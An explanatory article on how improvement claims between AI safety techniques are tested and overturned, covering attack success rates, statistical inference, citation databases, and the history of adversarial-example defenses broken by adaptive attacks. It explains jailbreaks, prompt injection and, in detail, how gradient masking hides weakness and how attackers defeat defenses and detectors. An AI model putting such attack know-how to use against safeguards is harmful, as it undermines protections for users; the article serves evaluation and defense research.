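# How claims that one AI safety technique improves on another are established and overturned

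## What does it mean to say that one safety technique improves on another?

AI safety techniques are methods for preventing AI systems from causing harm and people from misusing them. Some change how a developer trains a model, while others filter what users send to it, remove dangerous knowledge from it, or let researchers examine its inner workings. The paper or company announcement that introduces a technique usually compares it with an older one. An improvement claim is a statement that technique A does better than technique B on a specified safety goal. Such claims influence which defenses companies deploy and what other groups research, and some look very different after people outside the original team try to break the technique.

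Suppose two defenses, A and B, are meant to stop a chatbot from helping with dangerous requests. The company that makes A, the newer one, reports that A has an attack success rate of 10 percent, compared with 40 percent for B, and concludes that A is safer. Claims of this form are common. To interpret this one, a reader needs to know four things besides the two percentages.

One is the baseline, here B, the earlier or simpler technique against which the company measured the new one. How much it means to beat B depends on how often attacks succeed against the same chatbot with no defense. If they succeed 80 percent of the time, B halves the rate and A cuts it to an eighth. If they succeed 12 percent of the time, B makes attacks more likely to succeed and A barely helps, yet A still beats B by 30 points. Vague baselines are a problem elsewhere in AI evaluation too. *Principles and Guidelines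 for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that many thresholds for dangerous capability refer to AI raising human performance without specifying whether the humans in the comparison already have AI help.

The reader also needs to know the threat model, meaning what the attacker wants and knows, what they may change, and what resources they may use. The attacker could be a casual user pasting in a trick from a web forum, or a funded team with a copy of the model and a month to work on it. A may work better than B against the casual user but worse against the team.

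An attack success rate is the share of attack goals that a judge counts as achieved. The judge may be a person, a simple rule or another language model, and a lenient judge and a strict one can give different rates for the same replies.

The last element is the range of cases the company wants the claim to cover. The company tested a particular list of requests on a particular version of the chatbot, but its customers care about the requests that people will send next year.

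### Attacks and tests

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. The classic case is a photograph with pixel changes too small for a person to notice but large enough to make an image classifier mislabel it. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical limit on the attacker, which is that no pixel may change by more than 8/255 of its range. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under such an attack. A classifier that labels 95 of 100 photographs correctly without an attack and 50 correctly under attack has a robust accuracy of 50 percent.

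A jailbreak is text from a user that gets a language model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user usually hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads while working for the user. The model may then follow those instructions and, for example, forward private files. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) also counts it as prompt injection when a user types the injected instructions directly.

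An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small change to the image produces the wrong label. Jailbreaks have no such simple definition of success, as Rando and colleagues point out, because somebody has to decide what counts as harmful, and there is no natural limit on what the attacker may type. Attack success rates for chatbots therefore depend heavily on the judge, unlike robust accuracy for image classifiers.

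An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the system, including the model's internal parameters, and can calculate how each change to the input affects the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, sometimes with the model's confidence scores. Most real attackers on a commercial chatbot have only black-box access. NIST explains that researchers still use white-box attacks to test a system against the worst case.

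A static test uses a fixed set of attacks collected without regard to the defense being tested. It is easy to run, and anyone can repeat it. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against that particular defense. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argued that most defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections had been tested only against static attacks or against general-purpose attack programs given little computing power.

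### Three claims inside one sentence

The argument "A has 10 percent, B has 40 percent, so A is safer" conflates three different claims. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates them using a hypothetical drug trial in which 65 percent of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40 percent of patients on the standard one.

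The claim that the two percentages differ is descriptive. It concerns only the people who took part, so nobody can sensibly dispute it unless the researchers miscounted. A doctor, though, wants to know about patients who were not in the trial. The claim that they too would live longer on the new treatment is inferential. It treats the trial's percentages as estimates of the survival rate across all such patients, which nobody can observe directly and which statisticians call the estimand. The claim that the new treatment is better is evaluative. It depends on the inference being sound and on three-year survival being the right thing to care about, when side effects and cost might matter as well.

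The inferential step for defenses A and B can fail by chance. Say the company tried 20 requests on each defense, and 2 got through A while 8 got through B. If the two defenses were equally effective, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide about one time in fifteen. If the company tried 100 requests on each, and 10 got through A while 40 got through B, chance would no longer be a serious explanation, although the true gap could still be anywhere from about 19 to 41 percentage points. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, calculate that 75 successes in 150 prompts are consistent with any true rate between 41.7 and 58.3 percent. They report that the common collections of harmful prompts hold only 100 to 500 items, and that some papers use as few as 40. They also ran one attack on one model under several reasonable set-ups, varying things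 like numerical precision, and the success rate ranged from 71 to 85 percent.

A larger list of requests helps only if it resembles the cases that matter. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a trade-off in which more general inferences from a test score require stronger conditions and more extensive evidence.

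Unlike patients in a drug trial, attackers study a defense and look for gaps in it. Inferring from a static test how well a defense will work in real use therefore requires assuming that future attackers will behave like past ones. If that assumption is wrong, testing more prompts from the same collection won't make the inference sound.

The evaluative step can also fail when a defense makes a chatbot less useful. A chatbot that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so Rando and colleagues insist that any test of a defense must also account for any loss of usefulness to ordinary users. If A reaches a 10 percent attack success rate by refusing half of all innocent questions about chemistry, it might be safer but not better.

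A treatment can improve what is measured and still harm patients. In the 1980s doctors hoped that suppressing certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent sudden death. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, the drugs did suppress the irregular beats, as *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) reports the outcome for two of them, encainide and flecainide. Of 1,498 patients, 755 received one of these drugs and 743 a placebo. The organisers stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months, because the risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs. The claim that these drugs controlled irregular heartbeats better than a placebo was correct, descriptively and inferentially. The further inference that they were better for patients was wrong, and people died because of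 it. Attack success rate is a proxy for safety in roughly the way the heartbeat count was a proxy for survival, and Chouldechova and colleagues observe that most jailbreaking studies equate safety with refusal.

### Robust, or only more robust

Papers often claim both that a technique is robust, which is an absolute claim, and that it beats another technique, which is a relative one. Readers can easily mistake evidence against the absolute claim for evidence against the relative one.

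Suppose that on a static test, attackers get past defense A 2 percent of the time and past defense B 30 percent of the time, and the inventors of A call it robust. Another team then builds adaptive attacks against each defense, with equal effort, and gets past A 60 percent of the time and past B 95 percent. A is not robust, but it is still better than B, and the gap has grown from 28 points to 35. If the new figures had been 90 percent for A and 70 percent for B, A would have been neither robust nor better than B. If the team had attacked only A, comparing its 60 percent with B's earlier 30 percent would not have shown which defense was better, because B had not faced adaptive attacks.

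Results of that last kind are common, since people who break defenses mostly want to know whether a defense works at all. Nasr and colleagues attacked four filters meant to catch prompt injections and got past three of them more than 90 percent of the time and the fourth 71 percent of the time. Even 71 percent is a failure by any practical standard. But the team warned that its numbers are not necessarily comparable across defenses, so they don't establish how the four filters rank.

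Absolute claims are also easier to refute than to support. One successful attack campaign can refute "A is robust", while a failed campaign might only mean that the attackers got tired or ran short of money. At most, as Nasr and colleagues put it, a test can "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Some defenses for image classifiers are exceptions because they come with a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size will alter the label. Nobody has an equivalent proof that a chatbot will never say anything harmful. Relative claims are more modest and easier to support, provided that both techniques face the same threat model and equally determined attackers. But even a real improvement can make little practical difference. Against an attacker with unlimited attempts, a defense that fails 60 percent of the time may hold up barely longer than one that fails 95 percent of the time.

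### What can happen to a claim afterwards

Go back to 10 percent for A and 40 percent for B. Later work can leave that claim in one of six states.

| Fate | An invented example |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | An outside team writes fresh attacks for both defenses and gets 13 percent and 42 percent. |
| Shrunk | The outside team gets 31 percent and 39 percent. |
| Reattributed | The company had tested A on a newer chatbot than B. On the newer chatbot B scores 11 percent. |
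| Narrowed | The figures hold for attackers who can only type. Attackers who can retrain the model reach 95 percent against both. |
| Refuted | Adaptive attacks of equal strength get past A 70 percent of the time and past B 45 percent. |
| Later restored | The 70 percent turns out to come from a judge that counted harmless replies as successes. The corrected figures are 12 percent and 41 percent. |

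Shrinking, reattribution, narrowing and refutation are all reversals in a broad sense, because each takes away something the original claim asserted. They differ in how much of the claim remains. After reattribution, the safety gain is still real and users still benefit from it, but it came from the newer chatbot, so a company that adds A to its old model will not get the gain it expects. Trial methodologists treat this as a problem of internal validity, which concerns whether the thing under study caused the difference. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a study that lacks internal validity can still describe what happened, but it cannot support a claim about the cause.

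Restoration is among the fates because a refutation is itself a claim, and it can be wrong or applied too widely. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) identified 415 trials that seemed to show an established medical practice to be no better than an earlier or lesser one, then dropped 19 of them after checking them against systematic reviews. The heart trial is an example of the milder problem, a refutation applied too widely. Karakasis and colleagues accept its result in full, but argue that doctors extended it from patients with a recent heart attack to people with quite different heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied. They call the newer evidence in favour of flecainide for some of those people preliminary. Similarly, an attack that breaks A using white-box access does not show that A fails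 against an attacker who can only type prompts.

None of this applies when a better technique comes along. If defense C appears next year and lets through 3 percent, A is out of date, but the claim that A beat B is as true as before. Medicine has separate words for the two events. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* (Niven, Mrklas and colleagues, 2015) uses "replacement" for cases where a more effective practice supplants the current one, as when the clot-dissolving drug tenecteplase proved superior to alteplase. It uses "reversal" for cases where the current practice turns out to be ineffective or harmful, and its example is the use of those heartbeat drugs after a heart attack.

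Many claims are never retested. Gonçalves da Costa, Neves and Amaral (2024), in *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, looked for later studies that could check 89 of the most cited clinical papers. They found eligible replications for only 24, which leaves the claims of the other 65 neither confirmed nor reversed. Of the 24, 20 held up. This was a better record than in an earlier survey by John Ioannidis, in which 44 percent of highly cited studies had been replicated, 16 percent had been contradicted, and another 16 percent had reported larger effects than later studies found.

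## How is it recorded that one technique builds on another?

When nobody retests a claim, readers have only what the technique's inventors wrote about it. Papers that introduce a new method tend to name a flaw in an older one, describe a mechanism meant to fix it, and include a table in which the new method scores higher. Such papers make both an improvement claim and a lineage claim, which is a statement that technique A descends from technique B by extending, improving or replacing it.

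One technique can build on another without improving on it. If defense A takes B's training procedure and adds a step, A builds on B whether or not the extra step helps. But readers usually learn that A builds on B and that A improves on B from the same paper, written by the people who invented A. Those people also chose B as the comparison, decided how carefully to tune it, and ran the tests. The first account of a technique's superiority nearly always comes from the people with the most to gain from it. This isn't dishonest, and it is hard to see who else would run the first comparison.

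A reference list shows that one paper cites another, but not why. Two projects from 2026 used language models to work out the reasons across a large part of the AI literature. One recorded what authors wrote about which earlier methods they built on, and the other recorded which methods they tested against.

### A family tree of methods

In *Intern-Atlas*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a graph of AI methods from 1,030,314 papers published from 1965 to 2025. It covers 8,155 methods and has 9,410,201 labelled links. They intended it mainly for AI research agents, which they argue cannot reliably reconstruct a method's history from raw text.

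The team first had to decide what counts as a method, since authors use several names for the same thing. They started with 247 well-known methods and had a language model propose more. They kept a proposal only if its name appeared in the method sections of at least three papers and a team member approved it.

Next, the model received each paper's introduction and method section, along with the titles and abstracts of the works the paper cited. It chose one of seven labels for each citation.

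| Label | Meaning | Counts as descent? |
|---|---|---|
| Extends | The new method adds a capability or component to the older one. | Yes |
| Improves | The new method makes an existing component better in at least one respect and keeps the core idea. | Yes |
| Replaces | The new method swaps an essential component for a different kind of mechanism. | Yes |
| Adapts | The authors carry the older method over to a new field or task. | Yes |
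| Uses component | The authors borrow the older method as a supporting part. | No |
| Compares | The authors cite the older method only as a baseline or rival. | No |
| Background | The authors cite the older work for context or motivation. | No |

For every link except "background", the model then filled in an evidence record with passages from the paper describing the flaw in the older method, the new mechanism and any trade-off. It also scored its confidence from 0 to 1 and filed the flaw under one of 14 headings, such as memory use, training stability or robustness. An ordinary program with no language model in it then removed a link if the quoted words did not appear in the paper, if the dates put the older method after the newer one, or if the citing paper already had a link to the same work in the opposite direction.

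These checks stop the model from inventing quotations, but they don't test whether a quoted sentence is true. The team gave the model the papers' introductions, method sections and discussions of related work, but not their results. An "improves" link therefore rests on how the authors described their method rather than on the numbers in their comparison table.

To measure accuracy, the team extracted the family trees of methods that experts had drawn in 30 influential survey articles, and researchers corrected the extraction by hand. Intern-Atlas contained 91.0 percent of the methods in those trees. It also had a path for 89.7 percent of the 1,462 relations between methods, sometimes through other methods, and 92.0 percent of those paths had the right meaning. Individual labels were much less reliable. The model that built the graph chose the correct label 70.4 percent of the time, compared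 with 93.0 percent for a second model that the team used only for auditing.

The team attributes the errors to the difficulty of fine distinctions such as "extends" versus "improves". These errors matter when comparing defenses, because "improves" suggests that something got better, while "extends" only describes a design. The agreement with surveys is also weaker evidence than it looks, because survey authors learn about methods largely from the papers that introduced them. If a whole field wrongly believes that one method improved on another, the surveys and the graph will contain the same error.

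### A record of who tested against whom

In the second database, *LINEAGE* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) links two papers only when the later one uses the earlier one's method as a baseline in its experiments. This is close to the "compares" relation that Intern-Atlas leaves out of its family trees, so these links don't show descent in Intern-Atlas's sense.

The LINEAGE team collected 121,048 papers published at 17 leading AI venues between 2018 and 2025. A language model classified them from their titles and abstracts, and the team set aside surveys and papers whose main contribution was a benchmark. Finding baselines in the remaining papers was harder than finding citations, because baselines appear in tables, captions and appendices, often under abbreviated names. The team converted each paper to text with two different programs and had the model list the baselines in each version separately.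 Where the lists conflicted, the model rechecked the text and kept only the titles it could support. The team told it to leave out datasets, variants of the paper's own method, and methods discussed but not tested.

For each paper, the model outputs a list of titles. The list does not include the scores, the dataset, the attack used or which method performed best.

PhD students annotated 150 papers by hand, with two students per paper, and found 970 baseline relations. The model found 93.71 percent of these, and 92.21 percent of the relations it listed were correct. Both figures may be slightly too high, since the team also used the annotated papers to choose between versions of the extraction process.

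The team then removed about 73,000 links, or 31 percent of the total, leaving 164,948 links among 67,502 papers. It did this because popular baselines connect so many papers that almost all of them become related, which makes the graph a poor test for search engines. Most of the removed links were probably correct, so a missing link doesn't show that nobody ran the comparison.

The project was meant to test search systems, so the team gave 19 of them descriptions of a paper and counted how many of its relatives in the graph appeared among the first 20 results. Tongyi-DeepResearch, an AI agent that rewrites its own queries, did best in the main results. It found 31.87 percent of the relatives, and only about two of its 20 results were correct. Systems that searched online did far worse. Google Scholar found 7.57 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a model since superseded, found 7.24 percent. Systems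 searching the fixed collection found an average of 28.42 percent of papers one link away, but 6.68 percent of those three links away. Most systems were also worse at finding later papers that had tested against a method than at finding the method's own baselines. A person who wants to know whether a claim has held up needs those later papers.

The ranking of these systems is itself an improvement claim, but it compares results from different sets of queries. Because of usage limits, the agent was tested on a sample of 800 queries, while the main results for most of its rivals come from the full 80,000. On the same 800 queries, a search model called Qwen3-Embedding-4B found 32.74 percent of the relatives, slightly more than the agent. The agent searches with that same model, so rewriting the queries added nothing on this measure. The gap is less than one point and could easily be chance.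 But a database that recorded "the agent beats plain search" from the main results would contain a claim that the like-for-like figures do not support.

### What a refutation would change

Adversarial training makes image classifiers more robust by training them on adversarial examples. In the standard version, developers generate those examples with an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). TRADES, a 2019 method, adds a penalty when the model responds differently to a photograph and an altered copy of it. Its inventors reported higher robust accuracy than with PGD adversarial training.

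The table shows roughly how the two databases would store the claim that TRADES improves on PGD adversarial training. The entries illustrate the formats and are not copied from either database.

| Item | Intern-Atlas | LINEAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Link | TRADES "improves" PGD adversarial training | The TRADES authors used PGD adversarial training as a baseline |
| Flaw in the older method | A quoted sentence about lost accuracy on ordinary photographs | Not stored |
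| Mechanism | A quoted sentence about the new penalty | Not stored |
| Heading | Robustness | Not stored |
| Model's confidence | 0.9 | Not stored |
| Scores and attack used | Not stored | Not stored |

Another team later reported that the older method, when trained more carefully, does about as well as TRADES. Intern-Atlas has no label for disputing a claim, so the retest would get its own link to TRADES, probably "compares" or "background", and the original "improves" link would remain. Every automatic check on that link would still succeed, because the quoted sentences are still in the TRADES paper and the dates have not changed. The confidence score would not fall either, because it reflects the model's certainty about its reading of the text.

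LINEAGE might omit the retest if the sorting model classified its main contribution as an evaluation rather than a new method. If LINEAGE included the retest, it would add a link showing that the retest used TRADES as a baseline, the same link it would add for a paper that had beaten TRADES fairly.

A refutation could raise the standing of the method it refutes. Wu, Zhang and colleagues also built a program that uses their graph to score research ideas. It gives papers from top conferences an average of 8.48 out of 10 and rejected submissions an average of 5.84. An idea's significance score depends partly on how many papers link to related work for any reason other than background. A "compares" link from a paper that retests a method and refutes it would count towards that total as much as a link from a paper that builds on the method.

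Leaving the record unchanged is partly right. TRADES builds on PGD adversarial training, and no experiment will change that. Wu, Fan and colleagues define their links narrowly for this sort of reason, and they warn that people may mistake such graphs for complete or authoritative maps of influence. But the word "improves" is a problem, because readers will naturally take it as a finding.

Ordinary journals and conference proceedings have the same gap. In software engineering, according to *From Papers to Progress* (2026), one paper may report that technique A outperforms B while another reports the reverse, and nothing flags the conflict. Later authors may qualify an earlier claim, but the original paper stays unchanged. Researchers who notice a conflict have to investigate it themselves, and often trace it to a subtle difference in method.

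### Tools that label disputes

Some tools label disagreement. The best known is scite, a citation index that Nicholson, Mordaunt and colleagues (2021) built to classify citations by whether they support a work, contrast with it or only mention it. By 2021 it held more than 880 million classified citation statements. If it worked well on AI papers, a reader could look up TRADES and quickly find who disagreed with it.

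In an independent test, *Evaluating the Accuracy of scite*, Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown (2023) compared scite's labels with their own for systematic reviews that had cited retracted papers. Of the 98 citations that scite had classified, they judged 42 to be supporting, 39 to be mentions and 17 to be contrasting. Scite had labelled 2 as supporting, 96 as mentions and none as contrasting. On a combined measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, its scores for the three labels ranged from 0 to 0.58. The sample was small and contained no AI papers, and the tool may have improved since. But missing all 17 contrasting citations is a serious failure for a tool meant to identify them.

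Newer language models seem to be better at the labelling. In *Reading Between the Citations*, Ding, Rodríguez Méndez and Omran (2026) applied one to 127 papers on classifying the points in a 3D scan, a problem in computer vision, and got 8,260 labelled claims about other papers. In a check of 150 cases against human labels, the model scored 0.892 on a similar scale.

Even a correctly labelled negative citation may not be independent criticism. Ding and colleagues label a paper's attitude towards another work separately from how it uses that work, so a paper that uses an older method as a benchmark can also carry a negative label. Such a paper may well introduce a rival method. A search for negative citations could therefore return new improvement claims as well as criticism from people with no method of their own to promote.

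A label on a citation also doesn't identify which of a paper's claims the critic disputes. Two recent databases come closer to recording this. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) covers language processing, machine learning and computer vision, and includes a "dispute" link for when one paper challenges another's claim or result. Software checks each of these links against the surrounding text in the paper. *AskChem* (2026) covers chemistry and links individual claims, with "contradicts" as one type of link. Each of its 2.4 million claims comes with a source and a verbatim quotation, though its builders say their checks establish "traceability rather than full semantic correctness".

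A database of that kind could record that somebody had disputed the TRADES result, and a reader could find both sides. That would be better than a permanent "improves" link, but it would still only record what people had claimed. The critics could be wrong, perhaps because they trained TRADES badly or attacked it harder than its rival. To test the claim, somebody has to train both methods with equal care and attack them equally hard.

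## Why did so many defenses against adversarial examples fail on retesting?

Researchers have done this kind of retesting most thoroughly on image classifiers. From 2016 onwards, outside teams attacked dozens of defenses against adversarial examples and found many far weaker than their inventors had reported. Often the defense had blocked the attack used in the original test without making the classifier much harder to fool.

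### What the attacker may do

Take a photograph x with the correct label y. The attacker may submit any altered image x′ that lies within a distance ε (epsilon) of x:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The typical limit of 8/255 in this norm lets each value change by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it allows a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to many. A threat model of this kind specifies the norm, the value of ε and what the attacker knows. For nearly all the defenses below, the inventors claimed robustness against a white-box attacker.

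Most of the results concern CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images of ten kinds of object, such as cats and trucks. Each image has 3,072 colour values, each with up to 17 permitted settings, so an attacker cannot try every combination and needs a search method.

The usual guide is the loss, a number L(x′, y) that rises as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. The gradient of the loss shows how fast the loss would change if each pixel value went up slightly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats one step many times:

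x′ ← Proj( x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′, y)) )

The attack moves every pixel value by a small amount α in whichever direction raises the loss. Proj then moves any value that is more than ε from the original back to that limit. If a pixel value starts at 100, with ε = 8 and α = 2, four upward steps take it to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so Proj returns it to 108.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD to train classifiers as well as to attack them. They described adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

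min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters and δ for the change to the image. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the permitted change that does the most damage. In the outer part, the developer looks for parameters that keep even that damage small.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, because the loss has many separate peaks and PGD may not reach the highest one. Mądry and colleagues therefore restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached had very similar heights, which suggested that PGD was getting close to the worst case, although an isolated higher peak could still exist. Their best CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 46 percent.

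### How a defense can hide the gradient

PGD works only if the gradient leads toward images that fool the classifier. A defense can make the gradient useless for finding those images even though all of them still fool the classifier. Researchers call this gradient masking.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives a simple example. A classifier computes a score for each label, then converts the scores into probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. If a photograph of a cat scores 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, the probabilities are about 84, 11 and 4 percent.

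Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change which label scores highest for any image, so the new classifier makes the same decisions as the old one, and the same adversarial examples fool it. But the probability of "dog" is now about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The 32-bit arithmetic that these programs commonly use cannot represent a positive number that small, so the computer rounds it to zero. "Truck" also gets zero, and "cat" gets exactly 1.

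The standard loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. If z is a label's score and p its probability, the gradient of this loss is

∇L = (p_cat − 1)∇z_cat + p_dog ∇z_dog + p_truck ∇z_truck

Each of the three multipliers is now zero, so the whole gradient is zero and PGD leaves the photograph unchanged. A researcher who ran only this attack would record the classifier as robust on this image.

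Croce and Hein showed the effect on a published CIFAR-10 model whose scores were already so large that the gradient almost vanished. PGD was ineffective against it until they divided the scores by a constant. In their main experiments, an attack that used the standard loss left the model with 79.67 percent accuracy, hardly below its 81.30 percent on ordinary images. A set of four attacks lowered its accuracy to 40.22 percent. The model's inventors had reported 43.17 percent, so they were not misled, but a less careful test would have made the model look almost twice as robust as it was.

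### Four rounds of retesting

The first famous case involved much the same effect. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained one network in a modified way, then trained a second network of the same size to reproduce the first one's probabilities. They reported that this method, called defensive distillation, cut the attack success rate from 95 percent to less than 0.5 percent. They attributed the gain to shrinking the gradients by a factor of 10^30.

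Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, slightly modified a standard attack to undo the scaling, and it succeeded on 96.4 percent of images of handwritten digits. Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), explains the scaling in full. During training, distillation divides the network's scores by a constant called the temperature, and the network learns larger scores to compensate. In use, the network drops the division but keeps the larger scores. At a temperature of 100, the average total size of a network's scores rose from 5.8 to 482. New attacks that avoided the problem caused by these large scores succeeded on every digit and CIFAR-10 image tested.

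Carlini and Wagner also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. An older attack succeeded less often as the temperature rose, as the original paper had reported. With a better attack, the temperature did not affect how much an image had to change. Their refutation is unusually convincing because they reproduced the original finding and explained it. Distillation did have some effect. On CIFAR-10, it raised the average ℓ2 change that an attack needed from 0.33 to 0.60, but the attack still succeeded every time.

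Other researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) retested ten detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who didn't know about the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew the method but had no access to the trained detector. Six detectors were much less effective than people had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. Against attacks they designed for each detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

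One detector caught 98.5 percent of altered digits when the attacker didn't know it was there. Once the attacker knew, every attack succeeded, with changes to the images that were only about 10 percent larger on average. The detector had learned to recognise the changes that one kind of attack produced, so an attacker who knew this could produce different ones. Hidden gradients were not the main issue this time.

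By 2018 more researchers were testing their defenses against white-box attackers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine papers at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine defenses relied on hidden gradients. Some included a step with no usable gradient. Others altered the image at random, so a gradient calculated on one run was misleading on the next. The rest used such a long chain of calculations that the gradient became too small or too large to use.

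The team found a way around each of these obstacles, for example by averaging the gradient over many random runs. They kept to each paper's stated threat model, which matters because almost any classifier fails if the attacker may change the image enough. Their attacks defeated six defenses completely and one partly. The six kept between 0 and 9 percent of their accuracy when tested without added adversarial training, and the seventh kept 55 percent. The two defenses that did not rely on hidden gradients both used forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47 percent, in line with their claim.

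Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of a hidden gradient:

- An attack that takes one step does better than an attack that takes many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- Raising ε does not raise the attack success rate.

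None of the five signs could appear if the gradient attack were working properly. They help catch a bad test, but their absence is only weak evidence that a test is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that other researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although some hidden gradients show none of the signs.

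### What adaptive tests still got wrong

The obvious remedy was for researchers to run adaptive attacks on their own defenses, and most soon did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of new defenses with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, and got past all of them. Three of the papers had no explicit adaptive evaluation. The other ten are more instructive because the researchers had tried to follow earlier critics' advice.

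Some defenses failed because their inventors had stopped the attack too early when testing them. One defense combined several networks trained to disagree with one another, and its inventors tested it with attacks of only ten small steps. Tramèr and colleagues did not need a clever idea to break it. When they tripled the step size, accuracy fell from 48 to 26 percent. With 250 steps it fell to 10 percent, and with repeated attempts to 7 percent. A newer attack, which the inventors could not have used at the time, reduced it to zero.

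Other defenses were tested with attacks that had the wrong goal. One defense used a separate detector for each label, and an image had to pass only the detector for the label the classifier assigned. The original attack tried to fool all the detectors at once, which is much harder. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked only the detector for the assigned label, accuracy fell from 30 to 11 percent. More computing power would not have fixed the original test, because even a perfect search for images that fool every detector can miss images that fool the defense.

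Several teams tested their defense with an adaptive attack borrowed from an earlier paper without adjusting it, which made it close to a static test. One defense discarded pixels at random and then reconstructed the image. Its team used an established method to get around the reconstruction but did not account for the randomness. When Tramèr and colleagues added the averaging that Athalye and colleagues had used, the defense's accuracy fell to 15 percent.

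Retesting also showed whether some of these defenses improved on adversarial training, because their inventors had combined the two. One defense kept only the largest signals in each layer of the network, and adding it to an adversarially trained model reportedly gave 50 percent accuracy. The new attack cut that to 0.16 percent, so the addition had made the model far less robust than adversarial training alone. This is probably because adversarial training depends on finding damaging images during training. If a new component hides the gradient, the attack used in training fails too, and the model learns from images that were never very damaging. Another combination blended each input with other images before classifying it. Its accuracy fell from 57 to 43.9 percent on retesting, while the adversarially trained baseline scored 42.5 percent, so nearly all of the apparent gain disappeared.

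Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the inventors of all thirteen defenses, and twelve of the groups replied and confirmed the findings. The team wanted to test how the defenses had been evaluated, and they allowed that some versions of the techniques might still help. They needed no new attack methods. The difficulty was in working out which part of a defense mattered and adapting known attacks to it, and people who have just built a defense may not be the best at this (the incentives involved come up later).

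### A minimum test that anyone can run

Few defenses will be tested well if every test needs an expert, so Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, which gives a decent test without tuning. It runs four attacks and counts an image as a failure for the defense if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these replaces the standard loss with a ratio of differences between class scores, so multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the loss. The third attack looks for the smallest change to the image that alters its predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses no gradient, so it can succeed where a defense has hidden the gradient.

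Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For the 49 models without a random component, it found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in every case but one, where the difference was 0.03 points. (The paper's introduction mentions two exceptions, but its results show one.) Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for 13 of these models and by more than 30 points for 8. It also fell by more than 10 points in 7 of 9 tests on defenses that used randomness.

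Because every model was tested with the same attacks, the results could also be used to check claims that one defense was better than another. One newer CIFAR-10 defense had a reported robust accuracy of 66.9 percent, about 20 points higher than Mądry and colleagues' model had scored in its own evaluation. Under AutoAttack, the newer defense scored 26.93 percent, about 17 points lower than the older model's 44.04 percent.

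The public leaderboard *RobustBench* now ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its organisers recognise that researchers may adapt new defenses to this test, perhaps unintentionally, so they invite outsiders to submit results from adaptive attacks. They especially want these results when AutoAttack issues a warning that its accuracy estimate may be too high.

The organisers have good reason to worry because, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, for any fixed attack somebody can build a defense that stops it without being robust. Croce and Hein had tested AutoAttack on four of the thirteen defenses in that study, and it only partly succeeded against two that the adaptive attacks broke completely. It also cannot be applied directly to many detectors. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

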